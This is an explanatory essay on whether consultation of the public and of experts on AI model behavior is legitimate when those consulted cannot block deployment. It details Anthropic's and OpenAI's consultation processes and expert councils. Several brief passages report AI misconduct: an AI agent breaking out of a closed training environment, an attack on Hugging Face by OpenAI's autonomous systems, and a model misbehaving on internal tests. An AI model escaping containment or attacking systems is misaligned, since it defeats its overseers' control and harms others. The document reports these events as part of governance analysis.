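# Is Consultation on AI Behavior Legitimate Without the Power to Block Deployment?

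## What do AI companies put to consultation, and what do they keep for themselves?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, sometimes ask members of the public, users, and various experts how those models should behave. The companies generally decide for themselves whether to release a model, when, and to whom. The dispute is over whether rules that a company writes after consulting people have a better claim to acceptance than rules it writes alone, if none of those people could have stopped the release.

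Suppose a company asks a thousand people how its chatbot should handle political topics, such as whether it should give an opinion on abortion if a user presses for one, or whether it should describe a tax proposal in its supporters' terms or its opponents'. They talk it over for a weekend and agree on some guidance, and the company writes most of it into its rules. The company starts selling the chatbot in March, as it would have done even if everyone consulted had said that chatbots should stay out of politics altogether.

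Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%. So a rule about political topics mostly governs how the model explains an issue or a candidate's position, and only rarely whether it endorses anyone.

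### How a behavior document enters training

A behavior document is a company's written statement of how its model should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. A language model learns its behavior through training, so these documents don't control it directly the way software settings would. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes how this training worked in the early days of ChatGPT. A model first learned to predict the next word across a large body of internet text. Human reviewers then rated sample answers under OpenAI's guidelines, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", and the model generalized from the ratings to cases the reviewers had never seen.

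The newer documents shape models more directly. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution but was speaking for himself, said in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that such a text can serve as instructions to the model, but that its more important use is in creating and grading training data. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reported that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data, which is written by a model instead of a person. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as "the final authority" on the company's vision for Claude and says all other guidance should be consistent with it. Anthropic described some of that other guidance in *Claude's new constitution*, including supplementary guidelines on medical advice and cybersecurity requests.

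OpenAI writes the Model Spec chiefly for human readers. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company explained that the text usually describes behavior zero to three months ahead of what current models do. It trains models toward that target and has published a set of tests to measure the gap. It also acknowledged that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach a model something contrary to it. If the thousand people got a sentence into the document, it would therefore change a model's answers only if training taught the model to follow it.

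A rule the public wins through consultation might be only a default. OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. Anthropic's rule on politics is also adjustable. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally keep unsolicited political opinions to itself, but Askell and colleagues let businesses that build products on Claude change this within limits. Influence over a default is therefore worth less than influence over a hard rule, and a company can choose which of the two to consult on.

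### Behavior decisions and deployment decisions

A behavior decision is a decision about how a model should respond or act once it is in use. OpenAI listed good examples in May 2023, when it offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic process. The questions in its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) included under what conditions, if any, an assistant should give medical, financial or legal advice, how it should answer questions about a public figure's views, and how varied the people should be when someone asks for pictures of "a CEO".

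A deployment decision is a company's choice of whether, when and to whom to release a model, or whether to withdraw one. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), recalled that in the company's early years its staff were nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, the numbers that make up the model and allow anyone who has them to run it. Altman now considers the worry misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing successive systems so that society can get used to each level of capability before the next. That policy is also a deployment decision, and a far larger one than any single launch. Another is the choice to build some models for specialized uses and others for general access.

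Whoever decides which model goes to which customers also partly decides how widely the results of public consultation apply. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialized models do not fully fit it. Even a flawless public consultation on the constitution's text would leave open which rules those specialized models follow.

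Some questions involve both model behavior and deployment. OpenAI's 2023 list asked whether models that handle both images and text should be permitted to identify people's gender, race, emotion or name from a picture. If the public answers no, the company could train the model to refuse such requests, which is a behavior decision, or leave image input out of the product until it trusts the refusals, which is a deployment decision. The people who answered no may not care which it chooses, so long as a stranger cannot photograph them and learn who they are. The company has reason to care a lot, because the second option leaves its product without a feature.

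Phrases like "if any" and "be permitted" let participants reject a capability outright, which gives them a small power of refusal over part of a product. A company could ask the same question about the whole product. The limit comes from the remit, the question the company writes for a consultation, which sets what participants may decide or recommend.

### Consultation, consent, veto and contestation

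Consultation means asking people for their views while keeping the power to decide. The company in the example consulted its thousand people, because it could adopt, amend or ignore their guidance. Consent is a stronger requirement. When an act requires consent, it is impermissible unless those affected agree, and going ahead without their agreement wrongs them even if the results are good.

A veto, or blocking power, is the power to stop a decision from taking effect. It is different from consent, though writers often conflate the two. A surgeon who operates on a patient against her will violates her right to consent, even though she had no power to stop the operation. A regulator who can keep a drug off the market has a veto, even though the regulator won't be taking the drug. One of the harder problems in the subject is whether consent can mean much where nobody has the power to refuse.

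Contestation means challenging a decision before a body that can make the decider answer for it or change it. It usually happens after the decision and concerns a particular case. A voter who finds that a chatbot disparages one party's candidates could contest that behavior if a tribunal, regulator or independent board had authority to demand an explanation or a correction. Sending the company a feedback form is not contestation, even if someone reads it carefully.

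Legitimacy also has two senses, and much of the confusion in this area comes from mixing them up. Normative legitimacy is having the right to decide, or deciding in a way that those affected have good reason to accept. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people regard a decision or decider as rightful. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy but can't establish normative legitimacy. The thousand participants might leave pleased and more trusting of the company, while people who did not take part still have no good reason to accept the result. Conversely, a scrupulously fair process might leave most people annoyed.

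A stakeholder is anyone who is affected by a decision or has a recognized interest in it. This includes people who never use the product, such as a candidate whom a chatbot describes to voters. Companies sometimes use the word more narrowly. When OpenAI wrote that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves final changes to the Model Spec, it meant its own staff in research, product, legal, communications and other departments.

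### What the companies have said about who decides

OpenAI once planned to ask the public about deployment. In February 2023, it said it was in the early stages of piloting ways to seek public input on system behavior, disclosure mechanisms such as watermarking, and "our deployment policies more broadly". It explained that its charter commits it to avoid undue concentration of power, and that it would be failing in that commitment if it tried to set the limits on its systems' behavior by itself.

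Three months later, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, went further. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which discusses future systems far more capable than today's, they wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". They added that people across the world should "democratically decide" the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

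OpenAI's post "Governance of superintelligence" said the public should "decide" the bounds and defaults of AI behavior, but for deployment it called only for public "oversight", and only of the most powerful systems. Oversight can mean anything from a veto to an annual hearing. The post gave the power to restrict deployment only to a proposed international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would stay out of questions about what an AI may say. It also argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and would require something like a global surveillance regime that might still fail. So OpenAI never promised that ordinary people could block a launch, though it did voluntarily say that deployment was the public's business.

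The grant program followed within three days. OpenAI repeated the sentence about public oversight of deployment word for word, but limited the grants to model behavior. OpenAI said it could test behavior by running modified versions of a model against each other. That is a fair point, since a decision not to release something is much harder to test. But it meant that the first money went to the half of the problem where the company had less to lose. The results would also not bind anyone, "at least for now".

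OpenAI's language in 2026 is, if anything, more democratic than it was in 2023. In April, Altman wrote that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and be "not just made by AI labs". In June, he and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) that they wanted people, institutions and societies to shape the future, "not only" the companies. They also backed an international organization able to slow frontier development when needed. In August, Altman said in an interview that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" (covered in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). OpenAI's latest statement, of November 30, makes the same point in its title, *People must remain in control of the future*.

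Accounts of how people would exercise this control have not kept pace. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the November post leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but does not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would follow a breach. According to the same post, an AI agent had broken out of a closed training environment, and OpenAI responded in September by halting the training and testing of its strongest models. The pause counts in OpenAI's favor and set it back somewhat against competitors, but OpenAI made the decision itself.

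The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* called it unclear how democratic decision-making would work in practice while AI labs spend millions on political lobbying. When OpenAI published policy ideas in April for others to "choose among through the democratic process", Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that many readers wondered how much to trust the company's motives.

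Anthropic is blunter about where authority lies. Askell and colleagues wrote that "Anthropic's own official processes for legitimate decision-making" determine the company's decisions, including how it trains, oversees, deploys and corrects Claude, though outside factors such as government regulation can influence those decisions. If Anthropic, the businesses using Claude and individual users disagree over safety, the company's processes "get the final say". The passage is guidance for Claude on whom to heed, not a theory of the public's role. It uses "legitimate" to distinguish the company's official processes from the actions of thieves who steal the model's weights or a faction inside the company that bypasses the proper channels. A decision can be legitimate in this sense if it is properly authorized within the company, even if nobody outside has a reason to accept it.

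Anthropic offers outsiders information and a hearing. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, its president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that the company owes the public "an honest accounting" of its work, and mentioned that it had asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Such an accounting informs the public only after the company has made its decisions. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked the company to commit to always consulting the document's lead author and the latest Claude model on amendments, and to say so publicly if it overrides either. This is still a request for consultation and disclosure, and neither of the two to be consulted is a member of the public.

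Carlsmith spoke more frankly than either company does in its official writing. He told his audience at Yale Law School that a very small number of people write these documents, with input from colleagues, and that which collective processes should govern them is still an open question. He argued that if the documents ought to reflect the democratic will, elected government is a much better place to look for it than a focus group or a panel of experts. But he acknowledged that American democracy cannot speak for people elsewhere whose lives the models also affect.

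There are three competing views on whether consultation without a veto is legitimate. The harshest is that it confers no legitimacy at all. On this view, if the thousand people could not have kept the chatbot off the market, their weekend was only market research, and the company has no more right to set the rules than it had before. A more moderate view is that consultation can confer some legitimacy under certain conditions, but there is disagreement over how much and over what the conditions are. Candidates include a duty to publish reasons for rejecting advice and an outside body that hears complaints. Others deny that the public needs a veto. They argue that a thousand people picked for a weekend have no obvious right to withhold a product from the millions who want it, and that if someone must be able to stop a release, it may be better to give that power to an elected government or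 a regulator answerable to one.

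## What have companies asked the public, and what happened to the answers?

Companies have used some of what the public told them, which makes consultation without a veto harder to dismiss. Public input supplied at least one principle that Anthropic used to train a released version of Claude, and it changed some of the wording of OpenAI's Model Spec. But these effects are modest given that several thousand people answered, and outsiders can seldom tell which words came from the public.

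### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

The best-documented process took place in 2023. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help steer technology, asked a sample of Americans what principles a chatbot should follow, and then trained a model on the answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) described the steps in detail in *Collective Constitutional AI* and released the anonymized data, so anyone can check the count.

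The organizers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not match by race because their survey company did not track it. They also turned away people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. That is understandable, but it excluded people who know nothing about chatbots and are still affected by them.

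Participants read that the process would produce rules for training an AI chatbot, and that the researchers wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values. They then used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organizers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. One was that the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, and another was that it should protect free speech even when confronted with offensive content. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They never discussed the statements with each other, which Huang and colleagues acknowledged as a weakness.

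The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, hateful remarks, and nonsensical or garbled statements. They also removed some they considered irrelevant, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, which a change to the constitution could not achieve. Each person voted on only a few dozen statements, so the approval rates used in the next step are estimates.

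To choose among the 275, the organizers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted the participants into opinion groups by how they had voted. It found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. The score of a statement s is the product of the agreement rates in the groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Here P(agree | group A, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group A votes "agree" on statement s. Each additional group adds a factor. The score ranges from 0, when at least one group has no members who agree, to 1, when everyone in every group agrees.

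The cut-off came out at 0.723. Suppose 90% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one agree that a chatbot should keep its answers short. The statement scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and just misses the cut-off. If 86% of each group agreed, it would score 0.74 and pass, even though slightly fewer people overall would support it.

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives each group something close to a veto over the other's ideas. Even if every member of one group agrees with a statement, it fails unless at least 72.3% of the other group agrees too, and a "pass" counts against it as much as a "disagree". So the participants could block only each other. The formula kept the larger group from writing the whole document, which a simple majority vote would have allowed.

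The organizers chose the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not from a theory of how much agreement is enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution, then worked down the public's list from the top until they had 95 there as well. They wanted the two documents to be comparable, and they feared that a constitution of a very different length might disrupt a training method they had not adjusted. Those are good reasons in an experiment, but they meant that the length of the company's list determined which of the public's views were included. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half of the 275 fell below the cut-off.

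Finally, the organizers merged similar statements and rewrote each one as an instruction for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Several people merged the statements independently, then settled their differences by consensus. Huang and colleagues acknowledged how many such judgment calls the process needed.

### What the public's principles did to a model

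About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The 21 seed statements could account for a little of this overlap, although Huang and colleagues doubted that they had much effect on the final result. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality, and accessibility for people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe good behavior, while Anthropic's more often listed bad behavior to avoid.

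The organizers then trained two models with the same data, settings and random seeds. One used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's, so any difference between the models had to come from the principles.

The two models performed almost the same on most measures. The public's model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge, and Anthropic's scored 72.4%. On grade-school math problems, they scored 85.6% and 85.2% respectively. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and rated the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, though that difference was barely statistically significant. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, especially disability.

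When the researchers put opinion-survey questions to the models, the public's model gave answers that were two or three percentage points less like those of Americans in every part of the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the model was following the public's request for impartiality, which doesn't require sharing people's views. But it gave fuller answers to questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

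A company can therefore no longer claim that public input would make its model less capable. The experiment is weaker evidence that a model will do what the public wants. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution. They also let the model decide what to do when two principles conflicted, and the real disagreement is often about those conflicts. On a typical statement, one side of the vote led the other by about 75 percentage points. The researchers saw this as a sign of common ground that might cross partisan divides. But it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful, and they conceded that people who agree on a principle may still disagree about how to apply it.

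The researchers' process did not cover organizational or governance decisions, and they worried that they could do harm by distracting people from work on those decisions or by presenting the method as wholly appropriate for them. A company that cited this experiment as public approval for releasing a model would go against the explicit advice of the people who ran it, several of whom worked at Anthropic.

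### OpenAI's four answers

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments. In 2023 it offered ten grants, which attracted nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. In January 2024, the company reported that the funded teams had found public opinion changing frequently, sometimes from day to day, so rules based on a single consultation may soon stop reflecting public opinion. It also announced a "collective alignment" team to build on the prototypes.

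The work first affected the company's own document a year later. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published that February, OpenAI said it had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people and that early insights from them had informed some of its modifications. The full survey followed in August, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) shows much more clearly how an opinion does or does not become a rule.

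OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries. A third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person saw between five and twenty prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of judgment, with four possible answers to each. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to cover a realistic range of opinion, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four and explained their choices, without being asked to read the Model Spec. They could also write their own criteria for a good answer, which gave them some room to object if they disliked all four.

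Concrete answers have an advantage over the abstract statements in the Anthropic experiment, because someone may want a chatbot to be "balanced" but not know what they mean by that until they see four attempts at it. But OpenAI chose both the prompts and the answers, and acknowledged that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

OpenAI then needed to find out whether the public agreed with its Model Spec, which participants had not read. It built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to rank the same four answers according to the Spec alone. Where the ranker and the participants ordered the answers differently, the Spec might need changing.

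On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

That 80% does not show that participants approved of the Model Spec. If it counts pairs of answers, as the discussion of "pairwise preferences" in the same post suggests, ranking the answers at random would score 50%. The ranker is also an OpenAI model whose earlier training included data on human preferences, and OpenAI admitted that this probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. If the ranker and the participants both favor tactful answers, they will agree on those answers regardless of what the Spec contains. The figure also compares people's views with an interpretation of the rules, not with ChatGPT's actual behavior.

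OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in them, drafted changes to the Spec, and tested whether the new text brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher caught things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for instance, the researcher saw that participants would want the model to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But reading every response becomes impractical for a researcher as the number of participants grows.

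OpenAI acknowledged that it did not ask participants, under either method, whether the proposals captured what they had meant. It also acknowledged that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy", because people find such parts harder to interpret. Participants in this survey ranked some answers, and several steps later a sentence changed or stayed the same. They had no chance to say that their views had been misread, and a larger sample would not solve that problem.

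### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing the participants' preferences against its safety policy, product changes already under way, practical constraints, and risks that the survey could not reveal. It adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also distinguished clarifications, where people wanted what OpenAI already intended but had worded badly in the Spec, from changes of principle, where they wanted something different from what it intended.

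LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news report, said that OpenAI was updating its guidelines on political content as a result of the research. The proposals that OpenAI did not adopt notably included ones on political content tailored to particular audiences and on erotica for adults. The company later had a more public dispute over erotica.

OpenAI has a serious reason for caution about political content. A survey participant may reasonably find one persuasive message written for one user harmless, but the same permission on a platform with hundreds of millions of users could let a campaign write a different message for every voter. A company that follows its survey here could wrong many people who receive those messages but never took part in the survey.

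OpenAI designed its survey so that people judged individual answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. It then gave their views less weight, partly because they had not considered the wider effects. It could have told participants about mass persuasion and asked them again. OpenAI accepted that it needed more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes, and that future surveys should give people more context and time. Until then, the public's views are most likely to prevail on the least consequential questions.

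OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its instructions by authority, with the hard rules at the top and the defaults below. OpenAI said that public input would be valuable at every level, but that it would be less likely to adopt changes at higher levels, "especially at the platform-level", as the top level was then called.

OpenAI's policy gives the public the most influence over the settings that individuals can already change for themselves. There is a case for limiting public influence over the top of the hierarchy, which contains rules against helping with catastrophic harm. Few people would want a survey of a thousand people to loosen the rules on biological weapons. But people most need a collective say on the hard rules, because they can't change those individually.

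### Forums and interviews

Meta runs Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using a method called deliberative polling. Participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts, and then take the survey again. In an October 2023 forum, about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how AI chatbots should behave. Majorities were willing to let chatbots draw on past conversations and act in humanlike ways, as long as users knew about it.

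People at Meta's forums heard arguments before giving their final answers, which addresses a weakness that both Huang and colleagues and OpenAI found in their own work. But deliberation produces percentages, and somebody still has to turn them into instructions. "So long as users knew about it" could mean a notice on the screen every time or a line in the terms of service, and it was up to Meta to choose.

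Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 users involved far more people than any of these exercises, a scale made possible by having a version of Claude conduct them. The interviews gave Anthropic rich information about its customers' hopes and worries, but they are a much weaker way of setting rules than the experiment with 1,002 Americans. The participants already used Claude and chose to respond, so the exercise left out stakeholders who avoid the product. They also described what they wanted from AI in general. Someone who wants more time with their family has not told Anthropic how Claude should answer a question about abortion, and no formula like group-aware consensus turns that wish into a rule.

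### What reached released models

The model trained on the public's constitution in 2023 was a research model, and Anthropic did not use the full constitution in its products. Aviv Ovadya and co-authors report that Anthropic did use one clause from the public to train a released model. In its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic credited the experiment as the source of a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. This fits the researchers' earlier finding that accessibility was one of the subjects on which the public wanted something Anthropic's own list lacked.

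Only one clause came from the 95 ideas, although about half of them were already in Anthropic's constitution. Still, people with disabilities may have received somewhat better answers from a widely used model because a sample of Americans thought of something the company's staff had not.

It is unclear whether the effect lasted. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri says that Anthropic's 2026 constitution used none of the lessons of the 2023 experiment. This is compatible with what Ovadya and co-authors report, because the clause was used to train an earlier model, and Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory document by a handful of authors. The company was free to do so, and the 2023 participants had no right to be consulted again or told that their principles were being replaced.

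OpenAI updated the Model Spec within about two weeks after its survey. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the entry for September 12, 2025 lists "several other improvements based on public input gathered via a Collective Alignment process" at the end of the fourth of five items, after changes to the handling of confidential messages. The entry confirms that the public's answers changed the document, but it doesn't include the extent of the changes, and readers need other sources to work out which sentences changed.

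The same update renamed the top level of the hierarchy, which holds OpenAI's firmest rules, to "root." In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section meant to keep the model from encouraging users to isolate themselves or rely on it emotionally. In December, it added root-level principles for users under 18, including a ban on certain kinds of romantic or violent roleplay with teenagers. An August 2026 update refined the guidance on teens. These rules probably matter more to people's lives than anything that came out of the survey, and OpenAI does not credit public consultation for them in its release notes.

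The public may have had influence even where it was not credited. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that many changes since the first Model Spec had come from public feedback, which it gathered through forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". That may well be true, but the statement does not separate complaints sent through a form from the considered views of a representative sample, which are very different kinds of evidence about what the public wants.

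On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published its largest rewrite of the Model Spec so far, reorganizing it around five values with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to the growing abilities of the company's models, explaining that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the announcement closely and mentions no public input behind the changes, only a promise to keep learning from research, real-world use and feedback.

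The public might have had views on some of those changes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the old and new texts similar overall, but noted that OpenAI had moved its principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the root level to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. OpenAI had also dropped the sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. It described this as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. This is the sort of disagreement about values that the 2025 survey set out to explore, and a thousand people could have discussed it without technical training.

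Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with the balance its new Model Spec strikes. By the time people could answer, the company had already published the text and was testing new methods to train its models on it.

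## What happens when experts advise and the company decides?

Companies consult experts and the public for different reasons. If a random sample of Americans want a chatbot to stay neutral on abortion, their preference counts, whether or not they can defend it, because they will live with the result. A psychiatrist's warning that a chatbot is feeding its users' delusions counts because she probably knows. If a thousand psychiatrists agreed with her, the company would have better evidence of the danger, but no more permission from its users.

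Experts lose less than the public does by having no veto. Medical advice is useful even though a doctor can't make a patient take a pill. But a patient who ignores a doctor mostly risks their own health, whereas a company that ignores its advisers puts other people at risk, so outsiders need some way to tell whether it had a good reason. The advisers need enough access to the product to find problems and enough independence to report them. If the company rejects their advice without giving reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it knew better or just wanted the revenue.

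### The reviewers of Claude's constitution

Askell and colleagues thanked external reviewers for "valuable contributions and feedback" in the acknowledgments of Anthropic's January 2026 constitution. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, counted fifteen outside names and noticed that two were Catholic clergy. Brendan McGuire is a pastor in Los Altos, California, with a master's degree in computer science and math, and Paul Tighe is an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology. Anthropic said it would probably seek such feedback again from experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields. It also hoped that an outside community would form to critique documents like the constitution.

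Anthropic did not say in its announcement what the reviewers had objected to or which passages it had changed in response, so readers can't tell whether a reviewer persuaded the company to drop a bad idea or only improved the wording. The influence of the 1,002 Americans in the 2023 experiment is much easier to trace, since anyone can follow their statements from the vote to the training instructions. Because the reviewers are named, readers can at least ask them what happened. But naming them also lends their reputations to a text that some of them may partly disagree with.

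Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, wrote in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution* (2026) that Claude's constitution lacks the usual source of a constitution's authority because the people whom Claude's actions may affect had no part in writing it. He left open whether outside examiners would ever have "meaningful authority to update or amend" it. Fifteen well-chosen reviewers could improve the constitution, but neither they nor a larger group could supply the public mandate that Frazier finds missing.

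### Religious groups and a reminder for Claude

Anthropic's exchanges with reviewers grew into a wider series of conversations during 2026. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports that the company met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic said it wanted to learn how good character forms and what helps it hold up under pressure, since training a model raises similar questions. It said it did not want to align Claude with any single tradition.

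One session, with scholars who work on both neuroscience and character formation, led to an experiment. Participants kept returning to the role of other people in moral development. A mentor can act as an external conscience, a "safe other" to turn to when a situation pushes someone to act against their values. To test whether a model could use something similar, Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call the tool just before consequential actions, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When Anthropic built the tool into Claude's decision loop, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests.

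Anthropic gave no figures, and it does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from stopping to think. It could test this by giving Claude a tool that returns a neutral sentence instead of the reminder. If Claude misbehaved just as rarely with that tool, the improvement would come mostly from the pause and very little from the reminder's ethical content.

Even so, this is about the most favorable example of advice without a veto. The scholars did not need to represent anyone or have power over Anthropic, because the company could test their idea and keep it if it worked. But Anthropic also chose which ideas to test, and a cheap addition that makes Claude safer is easy to accept. The company plans to move on to how AI is reshaping work, institutions and the distribution of power. Experiments will settle much less on those topics, and some participants may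 tell Anthropic things that would be expensive to act on.

### Sexual content for adults in ChatGPT

OpenAI has received expensive advice about a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Its 2025 public survey had already led to a proposal on erotica, which the company did not adopt. But the survey could not show whether participants wanted OpenAI to launch such a feature, or how reliable an age check they would expect before launch.

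OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (October 14, 2025) introduced a group of outside advisers. They included David Bickham, who studies how social media affects young people's mental health, and Munmun De Choudhury, who studies how technology can improve it. OpenAI had already consulted some members individually about parental controls. They helped it decide which controls to build first, and their feedback shaped the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. The council would meet regularly to discuss, among other things, how AI should behave in sensitive situations. OpenAI kept the final say, writing, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

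Altman announced the erotica plan on X within hours. The Decoder reported that he had not warned his staff and that the timing added to their frustration. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue. In public he gave a different reason, writing, "We are not the elected moral police of the world."

Altman had a point. OpenAI has a weak claim to stop adults from reading lawful fiction, since nobody elected it, but the same is true of the council. Its members can estimate how many users would become dependent on an erotic chatbot, but that expertise does not entitle them to decide whether adults may take the risk.

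The council's concerns extended to minors. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which also drew on the Journal's reporting, described all eight members as opposed to the mode. They warned that users could become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly get access. One member, citing people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". At one point, OpenAI's age check was mistaking minors for adults about 12% of the time. Appealing to adults' freedom does not address that problem, which a council of this kind is well placed to point out.

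OpenAI kept working on the feature. It planned to start with text only, leaving out erotic images, voice and video. In early March 2026 it postponed the launch, planned for the first quarter, and gave no new date. It said it wanted to put other products first and mentioned internal concerns and technical challenges, but insisted that the feature was still coming.

Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. Other outlets summarizing the report differed on the advisers' role. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) listed advisers among those whose pushback ended the plan. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* called criticism from investors and resistance inside the company decisive, and said OpenAI also wanted to concentrate on its core projects. OpenAI had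 closed its video app, Sora, the same week. The company confirmed the hold to the Financial Times and, Android Authority reported, said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product.

The council got the outcome it wanted, but its unanimous advice was not enough to stop the work. The plan ended only after investors and employees, who had more leverage, also objected. Investors can withhold money and employees can quit, but an adviser who fails to persuade can do little except resign. Still, the council may have given the investors and employees their best arguments, and the research OpenAI says it wants is about the attachment its advisers warned of. OpenAI may also have been cutting side projects, and might have launched the feature if investors had liked it.

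The reported facts fit both explanations. If OpenAI had published the council's advice along with a reply, outsiders could judge between the two explanations. Instead, the public learned of the warning from a newspaper. OpenAI also kept the right to revive the feature despite the same eight objections.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Advisers can judge only what a company lets them see. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, but much outside testing has come late, when the model was nearly finished. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing misses too much. Some of the worst risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether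 its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo cited the Hugging Face incident, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems, as a failure that arose too early in development for final tests to catch.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic soon named Accenture, a consulting firm, as a partner. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying for their work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in the technology's spread.

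METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, is less financially dependent on the companies. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also assessed Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. But it needs a company's permission to study that company's training runs and internal discussions.

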